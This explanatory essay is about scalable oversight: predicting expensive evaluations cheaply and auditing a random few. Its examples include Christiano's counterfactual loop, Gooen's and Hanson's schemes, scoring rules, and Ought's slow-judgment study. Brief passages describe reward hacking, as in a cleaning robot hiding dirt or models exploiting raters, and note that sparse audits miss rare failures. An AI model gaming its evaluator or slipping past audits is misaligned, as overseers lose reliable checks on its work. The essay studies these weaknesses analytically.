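# Cheap predictions of expensive evaluations as a route to scalable oversight

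## The proposal: predict every verdict and check a few

Careful evaluation is usually slow. A laboratory may need months to repeat a published experiment and see whether the result holds. A good reviewer needs hours or days for one scientific paper, and an expert may need an afternoon to check an AI system's answer to a hard question. There are far more items to evaluate than people who can evaluate them carefully, and the UK AI Security Institute lists limited attention and throughput among the bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. One proposal is to have people or models predict, for every item, what a careful evaluation would conclude, then carry out that evaluation on a few items and use the results to pay, train and correct the predictors.

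The *evaluator* is the trusted but expensive process whose judgment people want, such as a replication team, a review panel or an expert. A *verdict* is the conclusion the evaluator reaches when someone runs it on an item. A *predictor* guesses the verdict cheaply, and may be a person, a market, a formula or a trained model. A *random audit* runs the evaluator on items chosen at random, with probabilities that the organisers fix in advance.

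### Scalable oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named the AI version of the shortage *scalable oversight*. They used the term for the problem of getting safe behaviour from an AI system when its designer knows the right objective, or can at least find out how well the system met it by asking a person, but cannot ask often.

Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans offices. The owner cares about roughly how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody will do that inspection for every training example, so the robot has to learn from a quicker check, like whether any dirt is visible. But a robot trained on that check can score well by sweeping dirt under the rug. They suggested using the true objective occasionally and an imperfect substitute often. The robot might learn that asking "is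 the room clean?" approximates the detailed inspection quite well, and later that checking for visible dirt approximates the answer to that question. It would also have to learn when each approximation stops working. As a first experiment, they proposed showing a learning system its reward on a random 10% of episodes (complete attempts at the task) and seeing whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with all of them.

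Later papers use "scalable oversight" more broadly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) applies it to tasks too complex for people to verify directly. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. Predicting verdicts addresses only the cost, since there is nothing worth predicting if no one could reach a good verdict even with unlimited time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that even if other methods let people determine whether any given action by a powerful system is acceptable, doing so for every action will cost too much, so developers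 will hand most of the checking to cheaper AI judges. Those judges are less accurate than the expensive process and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

The discussion of sparse rewards in *Concrete Problems* draws on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and co-author of the paper. Christiano wrote several early posts about training and controlling machines with rarely sampled human judgments. The plainest is *Human in counterfactual loop*, published on Arbital. In this proposal, each time an autonomous system needs human feedback, it consults a human with a tiny probability, say 0.001%. The human may take hours and may even answer long after the system has acted. Whether or not it consults anyone, the system predicts what the human would say if asked and acts on that prediction. At that rate, a million decisions produce about ten consultations, and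 one person could oversee a warehouse of machines. Since speed no longer matters, a committee could also fill the role, and Christiano even mentions a democracy. The occasional real consultations give the system something definite to predict, supply training data, and keep the overseer in practice.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why it is better to choose items by coin flip than to label a large set of examples beforehand. In the ordinary workflow, people label data, train a model and then release it, after which the world drifts or the model turns out to have relied on some coincidence in the training data. If the organisers instead label items drawn from those the system has already acted on, in a way the system cannot foresee, the labelled items cannot differ noticeably from the unlabelled ones. Good behaviour on the labelled items is then evidence of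 good behaviour on the rest.

A few random audits mostly provide evidence about the average case. If a system fails badly on one item in a thousand, ten random audits have about a 1% chance of including such a failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise concedes that a limited amount of expensive oversight is probably enough to prevent harm in the average case but may not prevent rare, serious failures.

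### Gooen's reviewer

*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Ozzie Gooen, 2018) applies the idea beyond AI, to research papers, charitable projects, risk estimates and much else. Its central example is a fictional reviewer, Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10 by a long and thorough procedure that many people trust. There are far more papers than she can review.

1. An organiser collects 100 papers and announces that each has a 10% chance of a review by Samantha.
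2. Over a month, predictors state, for every paper, how probable they think each possible score is.
3. At the end of the month the organiser draws 10 papers at random, and Samantha reviews those.
4. The organiser pays the predictors according to how well their probabilities matched the 10 scores. For the other 90 papers, the combined predictions serve as the estimate of what Samantha would have said.
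5. The cycle repeats. After several batches, outsiders can see how accurate the predictors are and whose forecasts deserve more weight. With enough predictions on file, it may become possible to train a model to do the predicting.

The scheme is attractive mostly because it lets the reviewer spend more time on each paper she judges. Gooen supposes that a reviewer ordinarily spends 4 hours on a paper and could spend 40 on the papers drawn for judgment, so 400 hours would cover either 100 ordinary reviews or 10 deep ones. But the predictors need time too. If five people each spend half an hour on every paper, they add 5 × 100 × 0.5 = 250 hours, for a total of 650. Holding the total at 400 would leave Samantha 150 hours, which is fewer than four deep reviews. With human predictors and only 100 papers, the scheme looks unattractive unless an hour of the predictors' time costs much less than an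 hour of Samantha's or the 40-hour reviews are much better than the 4-hour ones.

The scheme suits large sets of similar items, which is where Gooen also thinks it would be most useful. The precision of an accuracy estimate for a predictor depends mainly on the number of audits, and hardly at all on the share of items audited. For 10,000 papers, 4-hour reviews would take 40,000 hours, while 100 deep audits would take 4,000 hours and measure the predictors' accuracy far more precisely than 10 audits could. Once a model is trained, running it on each extra paper costs very little.

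A second benefit of the proposal is that predictors may write arguments and summaries that speed up Samantha's work and perhaps improve it. But the predictors have a financial stake in her score, and Gooen concedes that their feedback could bias her. Gooen's later note, *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, goes further in having the evaluator rely on the predictors' work. Suppose the predictors are well calibrated (their 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time) and share everything they know. An evaluator who then finds new facts will change the verdict in a direction the predictors could not have foreseen, so the prospect of new facts doesn't change their forecasts and only makes their pay more random. On this view, the evaluator need only absorb what the predictors already knew and check their calibration.

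That would make audits much quicker, and it weakens the case for 40-hour reviews. But the argument assumes that the predictors are well calibrated, which is what the audits are supposed to establish. If all the predictors have missed the same flaw in a paper, an evaluator who reads only their evidence will probably miss it too, and every forecast will look accurate.

### Hanson's historians

The day after Gooen's post, the economist Robin Hanson coincidentally published a proposal with the same basic structure but a far slower evaluator. *How To Fund Prestige Science* observes that prestige steers much of the money and attention in science, and that current judgments of prestige are crude and political, with groups of scientists voting each other up. Hanson would instead target the rank that careful historians would give a paper some 30 years later. The historians would weigh the importance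 of its topic, the truth and novelty of its claims, the soundness of its arguments, its influence, and the influence it could have had with more attention. Several groups, unaware of one another, might each rank the paper, and the median rank would be used.

Historians would judge only a few papers, chosen at random. Every paper would have an asset that pays out if the paper is chosen, in proportion to some function of its eventual rank (perhaps the logarithm). The asset's market price would then be a running estimate of the paper's deserved prestige. Traders could sell at any time rather than wait three decades for their money. Other markets could estimate a paper's prestige if a particular journal publishes it, and the journal could accept the submissions with the highest prices.

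Hanson also proposes a check on the historians who do the judging. Later historians would re-evaluate the earlier ones after another 30 years, and so on without end. Any given historian would have perhaps a one-in-three chance of being re-evaluated, with a good deal of personal money and status at stake. Hanson's later *More Academic Prestige Futures* extends the horizon to a century or two.

A market in historical rank would run for decades before anyone could check whether its prices predicted anything, whereas Samantha's predictors find out within weeks how they did. Hanson sensibly suggests starting without a market, by hiring historians now to rank random scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago and measuring how much the rankings vary with the time elapsed, the effort spent and the team doing the ranking. This would show whether independent teams agree enough for there to be a stable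 verdict to bet on.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Gooen's predictors need a payment rule under which they earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. Paying one dollar times the probability a predictor gave to the outcome that occurred, which is the obvious rule, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a predictor thinks a paper has a 70% chance of passing some threshold in Samantha's review. Reporting 70% earns, on average, 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58 dollars, while reporting 100% earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 dollars.

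A *proper scoring rule* removes that temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*: code the outcome as 1 or 0, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Under this rule the predictor who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for saying so. Saying 100% brings an expected penalty of 0.30, and saying either 50% or 90% brings 0.25. More generally, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of

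*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Nothing the predictor reports can change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, studying the scoring scheme when they should be studying the weather. In a worked example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Those figures add up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so they run from 0 to 2. Halving them gives the modern yes-or-no version, 0.095 against 0.21.)

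Random audits preserve the incentive to report honestly. If each paper has a 10% chance of review, every expected payment shrinks to a tenth, but an honest report still has the highest expected payment. To make a good forecast worth 5 dollars on average, the organiser pays 50 dollars when the audit happens. This holds only if a predictor's report cannot affect the chance of an audit. Gooen considers letting the judge challenge whichever predictions look most questionable, which might use her time better, but warns that predictors may then concentrate on the items they expect her to pick. Using market prices to choose the audits also breaks this condition. The scoring method can weaken the incentive too. Forecasters often get a "skill score", which rescales their average score against that of a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that this rescaling generally makes a proper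 scoring rule improper.

A Brier score on its own says little about what a predictor is good for. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split it:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

*Uncertainty* is a property of the items and measures how mixed their verdicts are. *Resolution* is how well the forecasts separate items that get different verdicts. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and the calibration error is the squared difference between the two.

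In an example with 100 papers, 40 would pass. A predictor gives 50 of them a 70% chance, and 30 of those pass. It gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of those pass. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two groups pass at rates of 60% and 20%, each 20 points from the overall 40%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The 20% prediction matches its group's pass rate, but the 70% prediction is 10 points too high for half the papers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The Brier score is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.005 = 0.205.

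Someone who said 40% for every paper would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but their forecasts would be useless for telling papers apart. Audits can also repair calibration. Once they show that forecasts of 70% come true 60% of the time, the organiser relabels those forecasts as 60% and the score falls to 0.20. Relabelling cannot add resolution, because it adds no information about which papers are good. Brier had noticed both points in 85 rain forecasts. The forecaster's scale needed adjusting, but even a good match between stated and observed frequencies would not have been enough to show that the forecasts were useful.

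The split works by grouping similar forecasts and counting outcomes within each group, so it needs a fair number of verdicts, and ten audits are too few. Brier scores from different sets of items can't be compared directly either, because some sets are easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery urge care on this point. A score of 0.08 on one set doesn't necessarily show more skill than 0.205 on another. If only 5% of the papers in a set would pass, someone who forecasts 5% for every paper scores 0.0475 without reading any of them.

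### Three uses and two errors

How good a predictor has to be depends on how people use its output, and the predictor in the example is good enough only for some uses.

People may let the prediction replace the evaluation. If a journal accepts the 50 papers rated at 70% and rejects the rest, it accepts 20 papers that Samantha would have failed and rejects 10 that she would have passed. That is 30 errors in 100 papers, compared with 40 if it rejected every paper, but few authors would accept even the lower error rate.

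The same forecasts work rather better for *choosing which items to evaluate*. If Samantha reads only the 50 higher-rated papers, she does half the reading and finds 30 of the 40 good ones, compared with about 20 if she had picked 50 at random. She has also read every paper she accepts. But she misses the 10 good papers in the lower-rated half, and nobody will learn that they exist unless someone audits a random sample of that half.

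The question may instead be about *an average over many items*, such as the share of a field's papers that would pass. Suppose the predictor's forecasts average 45% and the true share is 40%. Individual mistakes matter much less here, because statisticians can use a random sample of verdicts to estimate how much too high the forecasts are on average, subtract that excess, and attach a margin of error.

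In each of these uses the predictor forecasts a verdict, so its output can be wrong either because it mispredicted the verdict or because the verdict itself was wrong. Arbital's account of the counterfactual loop makes the same distinction, attributing any failure of a system with a strong predictor either to a mistake by the predictor or to a mistake that real human oversight would also have made. Audits measure how often the predictor gets the verdict wrong, but not whether the verdict is correct, which is why Hanson's proposal needs a further generation of historians.

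Choosing between 4-hour and 40-hour reviews means trading these errors against each other. Suppose 4-hour reviews typically miss a paper's true worth by 1.5 points on Samantha's scale, and 40-hour reviews miss it by 0.5. If the predictors' errors are unrelated to Samantha's, the squares of the errors add up. Predictions of the 40-hour verdict are then more accurate than actual 4-hour reviews as long as they typically miss that verdict by less than √(1.5² − 0.5²), about 1.4 points. Audits can show whether the predictors meet that standard. Estimating the 1.5 and the 0.5 is harder, because somebody has to know the papers' true worth.

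Random errors by the evaluator do limited harm because predictors can't foresee them. A consistent bias is worse. If Samantha always overrates long papers, predictors earn money by overrating them too, and the scheme spreads her bias to thousands of items she never saw. The problem is more serious with AI systems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that a model trained on human approval can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

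A predictor's past accuracy can also stop being a good guide to its current accuracy. One cause is *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of items judged. Another is *gaming*, which means changing an item so that its predicted verdict improves without a matching gain in the real one. For example, authors might pad their reference lists after learning that the predictor favours long ones. Continued random audits will eventually reveal either problem if it affects enough items, but by then the predictor will have been wrong for a while. This delay is most dangerous when developers train an AI system to raise its own predicted verdict, because the training then rewards the system for finding outputs that the predictor overrates.

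A machine predictor also has to learn from verdicts before it can replace any, and verdicts are scarce. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project of the research group Ought, estimated that one careful judgment, and so one training example, could take five hours. Its solution was to collect a few slow judgments and many quick ones, and to train a model to predict the slow ones from the quick ones.

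## Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Ought ran its project on slow judgments with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) reported in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* that the project mostly failed. They concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground for the problem and spent much of the report explaining why.

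They call a judgment slow if a person reaches it after reasoning, research or discussion, and fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less. In their example, a student is choosing video lectures. A website can easily learn which lectures people click on or "like", but the student would rather know what someone thought after tracking down the lecturer's sources. The fast and slow judgments agree if a lecture is inaudible, but differ if it seems useful at first glance and is full of errors. So a fast judgment is some evidence about the slow one, and it often takes almost no effort to collect.

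In the talk *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans warned against training a system only on fast judgments, for much the same reason that the cleaning robot should not learn only from visible dirt. Ought also saw predicting slow judgments as a simple case of *distillation*, training a quick model to imitate a slower, more careful process.

### Two tasks, three time limits

The Fermi task was named after Fermi estimation, the practice of roughly calculating quantities. People gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. For example, they judged how likely it was that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or that the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. In the Politifact task, people gave the probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The rulings of PolitiFact,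 a fact-checking organisation, served as the true answers.

Everyone answered each question three times. On Fermi questions they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 seconds for the slow one. On Politifact the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could stop earlier, so a slow judgment took at most about four minutes on Fermi and eight on Politifact, far less than the five hours Ought had in mind for a careful judgment. This also limits how much time predicting slow judgments can save, since a slow judgment took at most 17 times as long as a fast one.

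Evans and colleagues collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions from 619 people, and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements from 594 people. The median person answered only five questions in each task. For a pilot study, they hired workers online but struggled to find a payment scheme that worked. Some schemes gave people an incentive to answer 50% to everything, and others to look up the Fermi answers. Even a proper scoring rule may not pay people enough to make thinking worthwhile. For the main study, they switched to volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

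The models had to predict what a particular person would say in the slow round, whether or not that person was right. The evaluator here is an amateur who has a few minutes to think, and their judgment is a probability.

### Hiding the slow judgments

Evans and colleagues had a slow judgment for every fast one, so they simulated scarcity by deleting slow judgments from the training data. Under "light" hiding, they deleted both the medium and slow judgments for 60% of the question-person pairs and only the slow judgment for another 30%. Under "heavy" hiding, those shares were 90% and 7%, which left slow judgments for 3% of the pairs, or fewer than 200 on Fermi and fewer than 100 on Politifact.

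To keep the test separate from the training data, they also removed the same person's medium judgment on the question for each slow judgment in the test, and in 80% of cases the fast one as well. This makes the test cleaner, but the models could rarely use the most obvious method, which is to predict Alice's slow judgment from her quick answer to the same question. They mostly had to use other people's answers to the question and Alice's answers to other questions.

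The table gives the mean squared gap between the predicted and actual slow judgments, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best baseline, no slow judgments hidden | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best baseline, heavy hiding | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Told the true answer, predicts full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Told the true answer, predicts typical confidence | 0.111 | 0.112 |

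Always guessing 50% scores about 0.138 here, rather than the 0.25 it would score against yes-or-no outcomes, because many people's slow answers were well short of 0% or 100%. Taking the square root of each score gives a typical error of 37 percentage points for always guessing 50%. The best baseline did only slightly better, with typical errors of 31 points on Fermi and 35 on Politifact.

With all the data available, the best method on both tasks was a regression that pooled everyone's answers to the same question and modelled how they changed over time. It ignored the question's wording and the person's identity. Methods that modelled individuals, adapted from film recommendation systems, generally did worse, and the neural-network versions barely beat 50% on Fermi. A method that pools answers also cannot make predictions about a question nobody has answered. In Gooen's scheme, the human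 predictors would supply quick answers for every paper, but a model meant to replace them would have no answers to pool.

The heavy-hiding row looks more encouraging. With 3% of the slow judgments, the best baselines kept roughly two thirds of their advantage over guessing 50%, but this is weak evidence that a few slow judgments are enough.

Fast judgments are good substitutes for slow ones when the two are nearly the same, as they were in this dataset. The differences in scores are also small enough for chance to matter. For example, one method scored slightly better on Fermi under heavy hiding (0.112) than under light hiding (0.113).

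### A model that knew the answers

The models in the last two rows of the table had access to the true answer to each question, so Evans and colleagues called them "clairvoyant". The simpler one predicted that everybody would give the true answer with complete confidence. It did far worse than guessing 50%, since people are often unsure and sometimes wrong. The other, "Clairvoyant Mean", predicted the average probability that people give to true statements if the statement was true, and to false statements if it was false.

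Suppose a statement is true and three people call it 90%, 70% and 50% likely. Predicting 100% for all three gives a mean squared error of 0.117, while predicting their average of 70% gives 0.027. The improvement comes entirely from knowing how people tend to respond to the statement.

Clairvoyant Mean used no fast judgments and no information about individuals, yet on Politifact it scored 0.112, better than the 0.123 of the best ordinary method. On Fermi it did worse than the best method with all the data (0.098) and roughly tied with the best when much of the data was hidden. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that a language model able to work out the true answers would improve the predictions. If so, a good predictor would need knowledge of the subject as well as of the judge. The Politifact result supports this best, because there a single fact about the subject gave better predictions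 than everything the other methods had learned from people's answers.

### Why the data fell short

Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped. The pilot study had already hinted at this. Its Politifact participants had up to nine minutes but mostly used much less. Their estimates crossed 50% in only 12%, 11% and 5% of cases in the three successive extensions. Their confidence also grew faster than their accuracy, so their squared error tended to rise with more time. Similarly, *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that when people answer reasoning puzzles quickly and then get a chance to rethink, the vast majority of their final analytical answers were already their first answers. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that need more research and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little.

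Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. The team ranked people by their accuracy on half of the data and then checked the ranking on the other half. The results were consistent with the best two thirds of people all being equally accurate, which isn't surprising with a median of five questions each. The answers also carried little information, because people mostly gave true statements probabilities between 60% and 100%. The team suggested collecting more answers per person, adding practice questions, and asking for richer responses such as ratings or written reviews. Questions about preferences might also help. The team asked researchers how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

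Finally, each task had too few questions (fewer than 2,500) for the models to have much chance of learning from the wording which ones people find hard. The language models that the team tried to train on these questions overfitted, meaning that they fitted the quirks of the training examples.

### What language models change

The shortage of questions matters much less now that language models can read a question they have never seen, recall relevant facts and do the arithmetic without being trained on any judgments.

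It may also need fewer slow judgments. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained language models on many cheap labels from a weaker model and then on a few correct ones, assuming that a cheap label costs a tenth as much. Buying only cheap labels worked best when the budget was worth 64 correct labels or fewer. A mixture worked best at 256 to 512, and from about 1,024 upwards the cheap labels were no longer worth buying. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, needed only about ten to reach 92% accuracy. But these questions had right answers, and the larger models already knew most of them. A few examples can show a model which of its knowledge to use, but they may not be enough to teach it the habits of a particular judge.

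Knowledge of the subject is harder to test than it looks. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on predicting PolitiFact's rulings on its six-point scale. Working from memory, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and counts all six ratings equally. Given summaries of fact-checking articles, the best scored about 0.9. However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and when the search system returned six summaries, it found the matching article for 98% of claims. The high scores therefore mostly show that models can find and repeat a published verdict. The low scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have long overtaken. Testing whether a model can predict such verdicts would require collecting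 its predictions before the fact-checkers publish.

It has been harder to improve predictions by using information about the judge. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave language models people's answers to more than 500 questions and had them predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and the model's was only 0.20. On a scale where random answers scored 0.629, models given a person's earlier answers scored 0.748, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734.

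Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, could check whether the rest is just noise, as it might have been in 2018, because in one of their datasets the same people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question, which left each person's deviation from that average. About 61% of the variance in those deviations was stable between the two occasions, so a predictor could in principle capture it. The language model captured about 5%. In all four of their datasets, predicting the average of other people's answers beat the language model, much as the regression that ignored identity did better in the Oxford study. Training on human answers made the models worse at this. These were mostly survey answers, not judgments reached after long research, but they show that a model can miss real differences between people.

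Tests on considered judgments have had mixed results. Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, collected people's intuitive and deliberate answers to reasoning questions and had language models predict the distribution of answers. Prompting the models to answer with a variety of personalities, in proportions tuned to the human data, made the predictions much more accurate. The method succeeded at predicting a group's answers when some of those answers were available for tuning.

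In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated a South Korean panel that considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The panel's members gave their opinions at the start, after studying the issue, and after three days of discussion. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records, gave them short summaries of both sides, and put them through three rounds of debate. Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% at the start to 59.2% at the end. Among the simulated citizens, final support was between 31% and 49%, depending on which of six language models produced them. Using the panel's initial figure as the prediction would have missed the final one by only about two points. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, and each citizen's profile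 held only five facts, such as age and party. All six models gave the panel's real recommendation correctly when asked directly, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain the error.

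## Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

In 2019 a small team that included Gooen tried the scheme with human predictors and one evaluator, Elizabeth Van Nostrand. She is an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", blog posts that test a book's reliability by researching some of its claims. The book for this project was *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe since 1750. In *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the team called the project an exploration rather than an experiment because they made several decisions as they went along.

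1. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from the book, such as that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate.
2. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and wrote comments explaining their reasoning. They could see earlier forecasts and the running average.
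3. The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random. Van Nostrand had six hours for all eight, or 45 minutes each on average, and spent less on the ones that quickly became obvious.
4. The organisers paid each forecaster a base sum plus an amount that depended on how far they beat the average forecast.
5. Van Nostrand then spent another three hours on each of two randomly chosen claims. For the other six, she reread her notes a week later and answered again.

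The organisers found her highly consistent. Rereading her notes tested whether she gave the same numbers for the same evidence, but could not reveal a source she had missed the first time. The extra research was a better check, though it covered only two claims.

For most claims, the researcher spread her belief over the range from 0% to 100% instead of giving a single probability, to show where she expected her confidence to end up after ten more hours of research. The forecasters had to predict that whole spread, so they could lose points for being too sure even if their central guess was good.

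### What the scores mean

The organisers used a version of the logarithmic scoring rule. On a yes-or-no question, this score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the score drops without limit as that probability approaches 0.

The average forecast of 19 people, recruited mainly through effective altruism events and forecasting platforms, scored about −0.5, which is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that turns out to be true. Crowdworkers hired online scored about −4, as did Van Nostrand's own first estimates. That is roughly the score for giving a 5% chance to something that turns out to be true. These comparisons are rough because the actual forecasts were probability distributions over a range of answers.

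A few very narrow forecasts can produce an average of −4, even without large errors on most of the claims. For example, scores of −0.5 on four claims and −7.5 on the other four average −4. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates may therefore have been too confident rather than far off.

The pattern of improvement gives some support to this. Most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each claim. The organisers considered that the forecasters may have helped mostly by adding uncertainty, and that averaging two or three spreads had already added most of what was needed. They also considered that the first person to forecast on most claims was one of the best, and that later forecasters stuck too closely to the average they could see. They noticed that mixing a flat spread into the forecasts would have improved them. If the gain came mostly from added uncertainty, widening Van Nostrand's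 first estimates might have captured much of it without any forecasters. The organisers did not report that comparison.

The comparison with crowdworkers is weaker than the scores suggest. The organisers added this group after the first run. They paid the crowdworkers about $15 an hour, which limited the time they could spend, and did not tell them that Van Nostrand had chosen and would judge the claims. None of the crowdworkers used the more flexible forecast shapes that protect against large losses. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped for most of the forecasting period.

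These results rest on eight verdicts from one judge, and the team said themselves that none is very robust. In two smaller, earlier pilots with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, the average forecast predicted Van Nostrand poorly. The later success may be due to the extra effort or to luck. Many of the forecasters also came from the same intellectual circles as Van Nostrand, so shared biases may account for part of their accuracy.

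### What the forecasts cost

The organisers surveyed the forecasters and estimated the opportunity cost of their time. By this estimate, a forecast from the group cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Forecasters spent an average of about 30 minutes on a claim, and some spent longer than she did. The estimate excludes the organisers' own time, although they found that writing good questions was slow.

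*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* measures the benefit as the share of the improvement from Van Nostrand's first estimate to her final answer that the forecasts captured. It puts the ratio of benefit to cost at about 72%. Multiplying that by the 120% cost gives a benefit of about 86%, so the forecasts captured most of the improvement but cost more than the research they were predicting. The 86% may overstate the benefit, since overconfident first estimates are easy to improve on. The crowdworkers' benefit was negative, so adopting their central guesses would have been worse than keeping Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates.

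The organisers stressed that the method "is not bottlenecked by her time", since they could set the audit rate as low as they liked. But a low audit rate saves only the evaluator's time. Let the cost of having Van Nostrand research one claim be 1, let *c* be the cost of forecasting it, and let *r* be the share of claims she audits. Then *N* claims cost

*N*(*c* + *r*),

compared with *N* for having her research them all. With *c* = 1.2, forecasting 100 claims and auditing 10 of them costs 130. Auditing one costs 121, and auditing none still costs 120. The scheme saves money only if *c* is less than 1 − *r*, so at a 10% audit rate the forecasts have to cost less than 90% of the real research.

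The organisers also can't make *c* small by spreading the same prize money over more claims, because forecasters would then have less reason to work on each one. The team recognised that rewards would have to grow in proportion to the number of claims, and said they were moving the bottleneck from a few researchers to "prize money and competent forecasters".

The most obvious way to cut costs is to use fewer forecasters. If each of the 19 accounted for an equal share of the cost, two of them would cost about 13% as much as asking Van Nostrand. If those two supplied half of the benefit, or 43%, the ratio of benefit to cost would be above 3. But this would work only if the organisers could identify two good forecasters in advance. They could not do so reliably after a single round, though several rounds of audits might show them whom to keep.

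The crowdworkers were cheaper forecasters, but they were too inaccurate to help. The team suggested that junior researchers might learn something by predicting senior researchers' conclusions and could use their scores to demonstrate their ability. They might then accept less pay, because the forecasting would also train them.

Forecasts could also take less work if forecasters can *reuse* what they have learned. Someone who has read about English law for one claim may need only a few minutes for the next. This alone gives forecasters no advantage over Van Nostrand, because her reading carries over too, and she can share her verdicts with as many readers as they can share their forecasts. A trained model could save much more work, but only if there are many items to evaluate. Suppose a developer needs 200 verdicts to train and test a model, and then audits 5% of the items. Ignoring the small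 amount of compute needed to run the model, 10,000 items would require 200 + 500 = 700 evaluations instead of 10,000. For 100 items the total would be 205, about twice as many as evaluating them all.

Expensive human forecasts can still be worth buying if the evaluator has no more time available. Forecasters can work in parallel and cover hundreds of claims before a deadline. They can also act as a first filter, and the team pointed out that work with 10% of the quality at 1% of the cost would be a good bargain. But the team also noted that a crowd that predicts "no investment" for every start-up a venture capitalist considers might be right 99 times in 100, while the one start-up it gets wrong could be worth more than all the others.

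### When forecasters can influence the judge

Van Nostrand estimated informally that the forecasters' research saved her between nothing and an hour per question. Such savings matter less as audits become rarer. If she saved 30 minutes on each audited claim and audited one claim in ten, she would save an average of three minutes per claim. The research could save her time only because the organisers let the forecasters supply some of the evidence for the answer they were predicting.

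They tried to limit the forecasters' influence on her by removing forecasts and opinions from the comments and leaving the sources and factual points. After she settled on her answers, she saw everything, including the forecasts, and could change her mind. She changed none of her eight answers. This is only weak evidence that the forecasters had not swayed her, because she had already read their evidence and committed to her answers, and the average forecast was often close to hers.

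The filter could remove a forecaster's stated opinion and still leave a comment that favored one side. One forecaster wrote that the claim about Britain's legal climate seemed more likely true than not, that the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed arbitrary power and strengthened merchants, and that one part of the claim was hard to judge. Van Nostrand received only the second point, which still supported the claim, and did not see the forecaster's doubt.

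A forecaster can steer a judge without lying. After predicting that a claim will do well, they can post the best sources in its favour and leave out one that counts against it. The payment rule in this experiment could have encouraged this because it rewarded people for beating the average, so someone with an unusual forecast would gain a lot if their comment moved Van Nostrand towards it. Forecasters can also mislead a judge by accident, for example when they all miss the same flaw. The team called this risk a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and planned to repeat the exercise without showing Van Nostrand the comments.

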